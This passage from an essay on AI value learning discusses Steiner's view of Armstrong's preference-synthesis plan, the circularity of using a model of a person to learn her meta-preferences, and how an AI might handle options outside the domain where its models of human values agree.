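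Steiner likes this plan more than most, but he doubts that people's views about their own preferences are good enough to build on. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a powerful AI took them literally. In Armstrong's plan, such statements come first and affect everything below them. Steiner also thinks the plan specifies too many of the steps by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features for computers to look for, but the approach that eventually worked used large models with a lot of computing power and few hand-designed parts. He suspects value learning will go the same way. He prefers a system that learns a whole model of a person, which could keep the answers to separate questions consistent.

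However, he offers less to replace the final step. An AI that has to act will end up taking one action, whether or not it first writes down a utility function. Armstrong's plan at least shows where the choices are made, so people could object to the weight of three before the system used it to order a year's supply of apples.

### Using a model to choose the model

Both approaches rely on meta-preferences, but an AI already needs a model of Ruth to infer hers. If that model is bad, the AI may misread her complaints about it.

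Steiner accepts this circularity because any learner has to start with some assumptions. Even the decision to learn from Ruth, rather than from the evolutionary process that produced her, can't be learned from Ruth. He also denies that we need a deep justification for wanting an AI to reason about us in one way rather than another.

A circular process can be useful, as when we use our eyes to check whether they are working, but it may have several stopping points. Suppose Ruth says that people should go by her words, but she is visibly happier when they ignore her words and watch what she does. An assistant that begins by giving her words 60% of the weight will be guided mostly by her instruction to trust them, and may move to 90%. One that begins at 40% will be guided mostly by her behaviour, and may drop to 10%. Both then stay where they are, and each models Ruth the way she wants, as judged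 by its own weighting.

Steiner knows that where this process ends depends on where the learner starts, and thinks researchers need to understand this better. If nearly all sensible starting points led to much the same model of Ruth, the circularity would hardly matter. If they didn't, the designers' first guess would determine which desires the learner attributed to her, and asking her whether she approved of the result might not reveal that influence. Researchers could begin to test this with today's systems by starting several copies with different assumptions about the same people and checking whether their models of those people converge.

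### When every option is new

A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* raised a different problem: sometimes every option lies outside the domain of validity. The future will differ from the past whatever an AI does, especially if people want it to invent new technology, so an AI that tries to stay within the domain may be unable to.

Part of the answer is that a new situation can still be inside the domain, at least if we define the domain by agreement between models. Nobody had lived in a world without smallpox before 1977, but almost any reasonable model of the people alive then would have implied that they wanted to. Steiner mainly worries about situations that an AI finds by searching for extreme scores, and the commenter agreed that those are especially dangerous.

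An AI could also ask people what they want. In the discussion under *Some Comments*, a reader proposed that a system find every reasonable way of extending what people have told it, then ask them about the cases where these extensions conflict. This would probably work well for Ruth's lunches. Steiner doubted it would work for the distant future, because people give contradictory answers about situations they have hardly thought about, sometimes just to preserve their self-image. The cases where the extensions conflict most are likely to be the ones where people's answers are least reliable.

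Some choices still can't be put off. Suppose a patient's organs are failing, and doctors can offer only an artificial body. Five models of the patient score life in the new body at 50 and five score it at −20. All ten score death at −100. An AI with a strict rule to stay where the models agree would let the patient die, because they all agree about death. An AI that compared the worst scores would choose the artificial body, because −20 is better than −100. So the pessimistic rule can handle some changes that a ban on leaving the domain cannot. But it works only if a score of −20 means the same thing in every model, and Steiner lists comparing preferences between different models of the world among the problems he hasn't solved.
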